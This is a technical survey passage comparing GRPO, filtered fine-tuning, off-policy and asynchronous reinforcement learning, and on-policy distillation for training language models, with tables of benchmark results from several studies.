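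### Fine-tuning that includes the wrong answers

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO is a form of filtered fine-tuning. Their derivation drops the KL penalty and assumes that no probability ratio reaches its clipping limit. Because every token in an answer has the same advantage, the objective then splits into two weighted sums, one that raises the probability of correct answers and one that lowers the probability of wrong ones. They replace GRPO's weights with equal ones, still skip groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and call the method filtered iterative SFT.

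The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. All the runs sampled from the current model. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| SFT, correct and wrong answers | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
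| SFT, correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| SFT, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

With both kinds of answers, the fine-tuned models stayed within two points of GRPO in three of the four columns. Results were also close for larger models on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with fine-tuning and 92.1% with GRPO. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, GRPO led by 5.5 points, a large gap for a test of 1,000 puzzles.

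The method called "supervised" here samples from the current model, then raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, so it is a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. The experiment therefore mainly shows that GRPO's exact weights matter little. It gives much less evidence about whether ordinary supervised training, which only raises the probability of given answers, could replace reinforcement learning.

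Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO on GSM8K but failed completely on Countdown. The base models scored close to zero on Countdown, but the smaller one also scored close to zero on GSM8K, so a low starting score can't be the whole reason. Its GSM8K score was probably low because it didn't give answers in the expected form, which penalties can correct. On Countdown, the models seem to have had no nearly correct behaviour to shift towards when wrong answers were penalised. Training on correct answers alone worked best on Countdown with the smaller model but trailed GRPO by 18 points with the larger one, so the value of wrong answers in these runs varied with the model as well as the task.

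On Countdown, GRPO and the version of SFT that used correct and incorrect answers eventually produced much longer incorrect solutions, whereas SFT on correct answers alone did not. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by answer length, the bias that may also have lengthened R1-Zero's answers. They conclude that longer outputs are poor evidence of better reasoning.

### One draw of samples against three hundred

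In the comparisons so far, the filtered methods kept sampling from the current model. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) tested whether sampling once from the base model would be enough.

The task was artificial. In each problem, the model has to take a range of integers, apply filters and transformations, and report one number. For example, it might have to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and report the median, which is 652. A program computes the true answer, so the answer used for checking is always correct.

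Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, after first measuring each problem's difficulty by having the base model attempt it eight times. Chaudhry used three training sets: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved between one and seven times. For RFT, the base model wrote 192 answers per problem before training began. For GRPO, the current model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems at each of 300 steps, and each batch was used for one update.

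The tuning favoured RFT. For RFT, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of the three sets and used separate validation problems to choose the best. GRPO used only one recipe, adapted from earlier work on the same task. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three seeds. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Filtered method | Its accuracy | GRPO | Gap | Answers sampled, filtered method and GRPO |
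|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | RFT | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 19,200 and 19,200 |
| Mixed | RFT | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 19,200 and 19,200 |
| Curated | RFT | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 14,016 and 19,200 |
| Curated | Iterated RFT, three rounds | 70.1 | 77.8 | 7.7 | 14,016 and 19,200 |

Chaudhry registered the comparison on the curated set before training. The other two comparisons of GRPO and RFT came after the test results were known, but they gave both methods the same number of samples, and the gap was about as large. The extra samples GRPO got on the curated set therefore can't explain much of its lead there.

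The curated set tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from filtering prompts, as other researchers had suggested for vision-language models. If filtering were the main benefit, RFT should improve when its prompts are filtered in advance. Chaudhry had predicted that this would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated problems than with the full mixed set. Running the same model on a different machine could change its score by almost as much, 2.3 points, so curation may have had no effect.

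Curation also made no clear difference to GRPO, which already filters problems during training and adjusts that filtering as the model learns. On the mixed problems, 26–29% of groups gave no gradient in the first 25 steps, compared with 61–70% in the last 25. A set chosen once from the base model's results can't adjust to that change.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the base model scored 29.0% and the RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, while the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set scored 58.0%. RFT had few hard examples to learn from, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in its mixed dataset were for problems in the hard third.

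Two control runs showed that GRPO's gain depended on the checker. With random rewards, the model's accuracy fell to 47.7%, and with a reward only for stating a final answer in the right format, it was 63.7%. These figures use the model's most likely answer. When Chaudhry sampled answers at a temperature of 1, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any single-round RFT run.

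That control makes the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, who also sampled at a temperature of 1, somewhat harder to interpret. They measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 41.3% on 500 MATH problems, while Zhu and colleagues, using a different prompt and a temperature of 0.6, measured the same model at 63.2% on the MATH test set. Part of the improvement that RAFT shared with GRPO was therefore probably better formatting and steadier sampling, which almost any training on correct answers can teach. The final gap between RAFT++ and GRPO is still small, but "99% of the gain" may overstate how close the filtered method comes to GRPO in reasoning ability.

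Iterated RFT narrowed Chaudhry's gap by 3.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.2), from 10.9 to 7.7. It ran for three rounds on the curated problems, and the latest model generated the answers for rounds two and three. The gain is again not far above the variation between machines, and iterated RFT also trained on more answers and took more steps than single-round RFT.

The GRPO models wrote longer answers and more often hit the 4,352-token limit, and truncated answers counted as failures. Even if every truncated RFT answer had been right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would have led by 7.8 points on the curated set. On a second test with longer problems, its lead shrank to 3.0 points and the interval included zero. GRPO ran out of tokens on 20–55% of those problems, which is too many to draw any conclusion from that test.

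The study covers one synthetic task and one base model, with LoRA and three seeds per method. The three RFT seeds share the same sampled answers, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. More worryingly, single-round RFT hardly improved on the base model's most likely answers, so it may be a poor representative of filtered fine-tuning. Chaudhry claims only that GRPO beat this recipe at this budget.

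### What separates the studies

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the filtered methods that matched GRPO drew new samples in every iteration, while the one that lost by about ten points drew them only once. A method that drew samples three times fell in between. The studies also used different numbers of problems. Xiong and colleagues had 860,000 and rarely needed to repeat one, whereas Chaudhry's RFT trained for several passes on answers to at most 100. A model can overfit a small, fixed set of solutions even when it generated them itself.

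Filtered methods can still fail when they train on fresh samples. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT averaged 36.0% on five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 37.3%. At 0.5 billion, GRPO averaged 25.6%, but the model trained with RAFT collapsed to very short answers within 20 steps and ended at 8.7%, below the 19.8% it scored before this training. Removing the negative advantages from GRPO lowered its average to 17.0%.

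Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but their reward may have contributed to the collapse. It gave 0.1 points for the right format and 1 for a correct answer, and RAFT kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. When no answer was correct, RAFT could therefore have trained on a wrong answer in the right format. A weak model gives no correct answer to many prompts, and a filter that accepts only correct answers would have skipped them.

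GRPO and filtered fine-tuning differ in several ways whose effects have not been separated. In Chaudhry's runs, GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, compared with three for iterated RFT, and also learned from wrong answers. It may not be possible to assign each of these differences a fixed share of the gap between the methods. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on preferences, shuffled old samples did more damage when the loss pushed rejected answers down, so learning from wrong answers could help when the samples are fresh but hurt when they are old. If so, the 30% of the gap that iterated RFT recovered by refreshing its samples would have been a different share if learning from wrong answers had been added first.

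The learning rate is a less likely explanation for the gap. On the curated problems, GRPO's rate was five times as high as RFT's, but RFT did no better at the higher rate in the sweep. On the easy and mixed sets, the rate selected for RFT in the sweep was the same as GRPO's, and gaps of 8.4 and 9.2 points remained. Iterated RFT inherited the low rate without a sweep of its own, so the learning rate could account for some of the remaining 7.7 points there.

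The methods also weight prompts differently. If the model answers one problem correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, RFT keeps nine times as many answers to the first. Counting answers overstates the imbalance, because the gradient is small for an answer the model already gives reliably. If online RFT draws eight fresh samples per problem and averages over all eight, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets about 19% of the weight of one it solves half the time. Under GRPO with groups of eight, it gets about 25%.

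Yao and colleagues changed the weighting of prompts by varying how many answers they sampled for each. They estimated each prompt's success rate and gradient size, then drew more answers to hard prompts that the model could still sometimes solve. With the 1.5B model, this raised RAFT++ from 36.4% to 39.6%, above ordinary GRPO's 38.1%. The same change raised GRPO to 40.4%, so its lead over RAFT++ shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. With the 7B model, the change added less than a point to either method. Dividing samples better among prompts can apparently help as much as switching from RAFT++ to GRPO, at least in a small model.

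An experiment on Chaudhry's task could separate these causes. It would fix the problems, the total number of sampled answers and the number of updates, and independently vary whether the loss includes wrong answers, whether the sampler refreshes its answers 1, 3, 30 or 300 times, and whether each prompt counts equally or in proportion to its correct answers. Each of the 16 combinations would need runs at, say, three learning rates on one seed, then two more seeds at the best rate, for a total of 80 runs. GRPO training on the curated problems took about 8.4 hours per run on one H100, so all 80 would take roughly 670 hours, less than three times what Chaudhry used.

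The most useful experiment still missing would train on correct answers alone and refresh the samples at every step. If it reached about 78%, fresh samples would explain GRPO's lead on this task, and wrong answers would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 70%, the level reached with three refreshes, the rest of the lead would have to come from the wrong answers or the weighting of prompts.

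## How old the samples may be

Iterated RFT drew its samples three times and GRPO drew them 300 times. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta explored schedules between these two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained with DPO and varied how often the model generating the answers received the trained model's latest weights. They call the number of updates between refreshes $s$. With $s=1$ training is fully online, and with $s=100$ the answers come from a model up to 99 updates old. In offline training, the generating model keeps its starting weights throughout.

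Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on two tasks. In mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair combined a random correct answer with a random wrong one. In instruction following, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The table gives accuracy (%) on two sets of mathematics problems and the length-corrected win rate (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

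| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

DPO keeps most of the gain from online training if the model that generates the samples is refreshed only occasionally, but loses about half of it if that model is never refreshed. Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 (mathematics) and 46% on AlpacaEval (instruction following). Refreshing the model every 100 updates recovered the rest on Math500, and refreshing it every 10 updates recovered nearly all of it on AlpacaEval. The differences among the refreshed runs look mostly like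 noise. On Math500 they span 1.7 points, and the reported errors are 1.1 to 1.2 points even though they cover only repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training.

The mathematics runs also differed in their reference models. Each refresh in the online and semi-online runs also updated the weights of DPO's reference model, while the offline run kept the original reference, which may explain some of the five-point gap on Math500. Fresh samples alone were not enough for stable training. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in an online mathematics run, the answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. The instruction-following runs all used a fixed reference, so reference updates cannot explain the 30-point gap there. However, the reward model in that task favoured long answers, and the online runs had more opportunity to exploit this. The benchmark's length correction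 may not fully remove the effect.

The same number of updates also covers a different share of the data in each task. In instruction following, $s=100$ was too unstable to use. That task had only 1,000 prompts and used 32 per update, so the model would have gone through all of them about three times between refreshes. In mathematics, 100 updates used 6,400 of about 260,000 problems.

### Reweighting old answers

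Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh answers, because the proof that justifies PPO's correction for older ones does not apply to GRPO. The correction is a form of importance sampling, which weights each sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it.

Suppose an old model gave the correct answer to a question 20% of the time and one wrong answer 80% of the time, while the current model gives the same answers 40% and 60% of the time. Ten samples from the old model contain, on average, two correct answers. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each wrong one gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the weighted average reward is (2 × 2)/10 = 0.4, which is the current model's success rate.

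For an answer of many tokens, the weight is a product:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The variance of this product can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*. A few answers with very large weights then dominate the average. For example, suppose the logarithms of the tokens' ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that about 95% of tokens have become at most 10% more or less likely. A hundred old answers of 100 tokens each are then worth about 78 fresh ones. At 1,000 tokens they are worth about 8, and at 4,000 tokens it takes about 22,000 old answers to match one fresh one.

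PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This keeps the variance low but biases the update, because it ignores how likely the current model is to write the text before the token. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error that is proportional to $e^D-1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios over the answer. In a 1,000-token answer, an average absolute log-ratio of 0.001 gives a factor of 1.7, and an average of 0.005 gives 147. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the model changes.

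Clipping limits how far old answers can move the model. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token whose probability has risen from 10% to 13% contributes to the update only if its answer was wrong, since the update would then bring its probability back down. If the probability has fallen to 7%, the token contributes only if its answer was correct. Clipping makes it safer to reuse recent samples, but it does not completely remove the mismatch between the model that produced them and the model being trained, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

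### Asynchronous training and how it fails

Developers accept old samples mainly to save time. Answers vary greatly in length, and hardware sits idle while a trainer waits for the slowest one. The wait is longer with agents. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that a single round of attempts at software tasks can take more than 100 minutes. Asynchronous training generates answers while it updates the model, so the model has already changed by the time the answers arrive.

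The problem of old samples predates language models. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an OpenAI game-playing system in which data from the start of a game could be an hour old by the time it was used for training. Older data slowed learning considerably. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) found that even a small delay between sampling and training hurt the ordinary PPO objective. When PPO's clipping compared the current policy with a recent one instead of the one that had produced the data, performance held up until the delay reached about eight rounds of sampling and training.

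Zheng and colleagues delayed every batch of answers by a fixed number of updates, up to 256, and used each answer once. With longer delays, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned more slowly under GRPO and reached a lower accuracy. To test whether the old answers themselves caused this, they removed GRPO's clipping. With a delay of 256 updates, the unclipped run at first did much better than the clipped one, and sometimes matched training on fresh answers, but it eventually collapsed. The old answers evidently still contained useful information that clipping had discarded. As answers age, more of their tokens fall outside the clipping limits, disproportionately those where the model was unsure how to continue.

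Zheng and colleagues propose M2PO, which removes only the most extreme tokens from each batch, until the average squared log-ratio of the tokens subject to the limit is at most 0.04. With a delay of 256 updates, this reduced the share of discarded tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. They report that M2PO matched training on fresh answers for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. But a later paper that proposes a competing method, *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), trained two small models with a lag of 32 updates and found that M2PO's accuracy peaked and then declined.

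Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced the collapse to particular tokens. They generated enough answers for 1,024 updates at a time and let the ratios range from 0 to 5 instead of 0.8 to 1.2. Before the collapse, the tokens of wrong answers became much less likely under the current model than under the model that wrote them, some by a factor of more than 10,000. Excluding only those tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but excluding the tokens after them did.

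This results from the bias of token-level weights. Once the model almost never writes the beginning of a wrong answer, it would almost never reach the later tokens, but the update keeps lowering their probability. Fresh sampling largely corrects this because a wrong answer appears less often as the model unlearns it, whereas a stored answer stays in the dataset. This may also help explain why, in Tang and colleagues' preference experiments, shuffled old samples did more damage when the loss lowered the probability of rejected answers. Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, drops a wrong answer entirely as soon as one of its tokens falls below the threshold.

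*BAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's entropy falls faster on older data, so the model's outputs become less varied and it explores less even before training breaks down.

### Lag and learning rate

Counting updates is a crude way to measure a sample's age, because one large update can change a model more than several small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without special correction for old data. The table shows the update at which training collapsed for each combination of settings, which was the same for both models.

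| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the time between refreshes. In further runs, the limit was between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so a developer who doubles the time between refreshes has to halve the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the timing of the collapse depended only on the learning rate. Near the limit, a run that later collapsed could look just like a healthy one for most of its length, with rising rewards and scores on test problems, until the reward suddenly dropped. Lowering the learning rate a little may therefore only postpone a collapse. In these runs, one possible warning sign, a growing similarity between successive gradients,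 appeared only shortly before the collapse.

Song, Xu and colleagues ran most of the settings only once. They recorded collapse times only at refreshes, so the times are coarse. The limit also does not apply to other methods. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with 100 updates between refreshes. The product of the two is more than 30 times the limit for the Llama-3.2 models, but DPO remained stable. At the same learning rates, GRPO took twice as many updates to collapse with Qwen3-8B as with the Llama models. Song, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the limit for each model and training setup.

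### When old data leaves the best policy alone

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask what form an update must take to work with samples from any source. Their test, which they call consistency, is whether a model that has already reached the best policy would stay there. They prove that updates that give each answer a single weight can pass this test in only two ways.

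One is to weight each answer by the full product of token ratios, which has the variance problem described above. The other is to include the KL penalty in the reward and subtract the right baseline. This works because of the identity behind DPO. For the best policy $\pi^*$, the penalised reward $r-\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z$, which is the same for every answer that the reference can give, right or wrong. Subtracting $\beta\log Z$ as the baseline therefore leaves each of these answers with an advantage of zero, whichever policy wrote it.

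Suppose the reference model gives a correct and a wrong answer 50% of the time each, and $\beta=0.5$. The best policy gives the correct answer 88.1% of the time. Its penalised reward is $1-0.5\ln(0.881/0.5)=0.72$ for the correct answer and $0-0.5\ln(0.119/0.5)=0.72$ for the wrong one. Any mixture of the two answers also averages 0.72, so the average over a group of old samples can serve as the baseline. Without the penalty, the rewards stay at 1 and 0, and training on a fixed dataset that contains both answers keeps pushing their probabilities apart.

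Tian and colleagues trained GRPO with token-level ratios and no KL penalty, so their runs follow neither route. The theorem assumes one weight per answer, so it does not strictly cover these runs, and it gives no assurance that such training would settle at the best policy. Even a consistent update guarantees only that the model would stay at the optimum once there, not that it would get there from limited data. Cao and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for the KL route with the group average as its baseline, but it requires the data to cover every policy the model might adopt. Shifting the baseline by a suitable constant makes training more conservative about answers that the data cover poorly. The data then need to cover only the policy against which the result is compared, which is a much weaker requirement.

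### One draw for the whole run

If stored answers remain useful for a thousand updates, a developer might generate all of them before training starts. The generating and training hardware would no longer have to exchange weights, and other runs could reuse the same answers. Tian and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reducing the number of times the model generated new answers. Every run made 4,096 updates and used the same total number of answers. The table shows three of the five mathematics benchmarks included in the average.

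| Method | Rounds of generation | Average | AMC24 | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,024 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 29.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 41.8 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 78.2 |
| μ-GRPO | 8 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 30.8 | 82.9 |
| μ-GRPO | 4 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 81.7 |
| μ-GRPO | 2 | 46.1 | 40.6 | 28.1 | 79.1 |
| μ-GRPO | 1 | 45.7 | 37.2 | 26.0 | 82.3 |

μ-GRPO with one round of generation is fully offline, and it came within 1.6 points of ordinary GRPO. It also beat GRPO with four rounds of generation by 3.9 points, so handling old answers well helped more here than refreshing them three more times. The gap was much larger in Chaudhry's experiment, where fine-tuning on a single draw of correct answers trailed GRPO by about ten points. But Chaudhry had at most 100 problems, compared with about 40,000 here, and the offline μ-GRPO run also learned from wrong answers.

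The loss is larger than average on hard problems. Going from four rounds to one lowered μ-GRPO's score by 10 points on AMC24 and 5.5 on AIME24, but did not lower it on MATH500, which is easier. AMC24 and AIME24 are small tests, so the exact figures are unreliable, but there is a good reason to expect larger losses on hard problems. If training on other problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1% to 10%, the share of new groups of eight answers that are all wrong, and so give GRPO no learning signal, falls from 92% to 43%. Offline training does not sample new groups, so it misses this improvement.

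The scores may also overstate how well the runs with old data did. Tian and colleagues evaluated each model every 200 updates and reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves. Training on old data tends to fail by peaking and then collapsing, and a run that did so would still get a good score. μ-GRPO with four rounds matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models and scored 2.1 points lower on the largest, Qwen3-8B-Base.

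Using older samples saves time, though less than the word "offline" suggests. All the runs generated the same number of answers, so the time saved came from generating them in larger batches and switching less often between generation and training. With four rounds, training was 1.53 times as fast on average. For a programming model it was 2.16 times as fast, with nearly the same accuracy (38.6% compared with 39.3%). Running generation and training in parallel gave a similar benefit. Allowing a lag of 1,024 updates instead of 4 cut training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.3 to 17.4 hours, again with almost no change in accuracy.

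Tian and colleagues also tried a smaller fixed dataset, with eight answers per problem and a single pass through the data. The model averaged 44.2% with the data split into 1,259 updates and 41.9% with 157. They conclude that extra updates can outweigh the harm from older samples. But the batch size, the number of updates and the age of the samples all changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of age. Short offline tests are even less demanding. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the offline runs last 400 updates and use only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. A method could remain stable for that long and still collapse in a run of several thousand updates.

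Tian and colleagues also compared μ-GRPO only with other forms of GRPO, not with SFT on the correct answers from the same large pool. Their results support the claim that a large pool of old answers can take a model most of the way to online GRPO's accuracy on these benchmarks, but they do not show that reinforcement learning is needed to get that benefit.

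## Distillation and who writes the training text

The old answers in those experiments came from the model being trained, but in a widely cited result from January 2025, they came from a different model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other had only SFT, on 800,000 examples generated with R1, DeepSeek's finished reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved in one attempt. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

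| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model, which never trained on its own answers, scored higher in every comparison, which seems to refute the importance of on-policy learning. A weak reinforcement learning recipe explains little of the gap. *DAPO* (2025) describes a run from the same base model that reached 50% on AIME 2024 in half as many reinforcement learning steps. The recipe matters a good deal, since plain GRPO reached only 30% in that study, but even the improved recipe stayed more than 22 points below the distilled model.

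The student benefited from exploration that had already taken place in R1, a far larger model. Reinforcement learning had found and strengthened the long reasoning in R1's answers, and SFT copied it into the student. Small models can apparently imitate long reasoning that they struggle to develop themselves. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. A later reinforcement learning run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT on R1's answers scored 55.5%.

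DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The savings depend on someone having already paid to train R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

The teacher's answers don't all have to be correct. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's answers to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and did not filter them, although about 15% were wrong. The paper links distillation's advantage to more flexible reasoning, which a student could learn even from a solution with a wrong final answer.

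### Errors that compound with length

A weakness of SFT on a teacher's text is that the student only learns to predict tokens that follow the teacher's writing. At test time, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher never makes. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

Research on imitation learning, in which a robot or game-playing program copies an expert, had analysed the problem long before. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a learner $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi_E$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. If it then acts alone for $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, its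 expected total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square arises because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps.

For example, suppose a learner has to repeat the previous bit of a sequence and flips it by mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. If it is always given the correct previous bit, those flips are its only mistakes. If it reads its own output instead, one flip makes every later bit wrong until it flips again. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for such errors gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000.

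Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then lets that policy act, records the situations the policy gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each of them. The new examples join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

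where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows only linearly with length. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when one mistake ruins everything that follows, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the old one. The error $\varepsilon_N$ may also be larger than $\varepsilon$, because the expert's advice in strange situations can be harder to learn.

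Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, calls the application to language models more of an analogy, since distillation compares probability distributions and does not count disagreements. A token the teacher would not have chosen is often a harmless change of wording. The bound is also uninformative at the lengths that reasoning models use. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$, it allows an error at every step, yet the distilled Qwen model did well with answers of thousands of tokens. R1's answers probably helped because they include failed attempts and corrections, so the student trains on some examples of recovering from mistakes. Researchers also disagree about whether the mismatch does serious harm in ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues cite doubts from one paper and findings from several others that the mismatch leads to poor text.

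### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the loop works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt. It has already had SFT, so its text is good enough for the teacher's scores to be useful.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer and computes, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. It generates no text.
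3. The trainer measures the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and averages over the answer.
4. An update to the student reduces this divergence, treating the answer as fixed data.
5. The updated student writes the next answers.

Because of the fourth step, the update ignores how a different early token would have changed the rest of the answer. *MiniLLM* (2023) includes that effect by minimising the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers, which also penalises the student for an early token that leads to text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their version is simpler and more stable, since *MiniLLM* needs several extra techniques to control high variance, reward hacking and a bias in answer length.

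*MiniLLM* uses the reverse KL because a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write and does better to concentrate on the teacher's most likely text. This makes the student's output less varied, an effect Agarwal and colleagues measured in summaries. In their experiments, the reverse KL was much better for instruction following, while the forward KL did well on GSM8K.

These comparisons are the cleanest evidence on who should write the training text, because the teacher stayed the same while the source of the answers changed. The students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On average, training on the student's own answers produced 2.1 times as much improvement over the starting student as standard distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. In summarisation,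 a student that wrote its own summaries for 5% of the articles did better than one distilled on the full set of human-written summaries. But these models are small by current standards, and the arithmetic teacher solved only 27.9% of the GSM8K problems.

Thinking Machines Lab brought on-policy distillation wider attention in October 2025. The lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on a public dataset of reasoning traces, then used Qwen3-32B as its teacher. The lab argues that reinforcement learning extracts a fixed amount of information from each attempt, however long it is, whereas a teacher can mark the token where the student made an arithmetic mistake.

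McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports 70% accuracy on AIME 2024 and 1,800 GPU hours for distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. These are Thinking Machines' own claims. The GPU hours probably come from an earlier experiment by Qwen3's developers, whose recipe the lab was replicating, and not from the lab's run that reached 70%. The thirtyfold saving in McKay's title must use another baseline, most likely SFT on text that the teacher first has to generate. The tenfold saving over reinforcement learning holds only if a suitable teacher already exists.

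### Merging specialists in 2026

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use the method and report substantial gains. During 2026 it also became a common way to combine several models into one. Developers first train a specialist copy of a model on each kind of task, usually with reinforcement learning. A single student then answers prompts of every kind, and the specialist for each kind scores the answers.

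*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten such teachers, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Only one teacher scores each answer, so adding specialists does not increase the compute needed for scoring. Solar Open 2's teachers have 250 billion parameters each and do not fit on the accelerators together, so its developers load one at a time.

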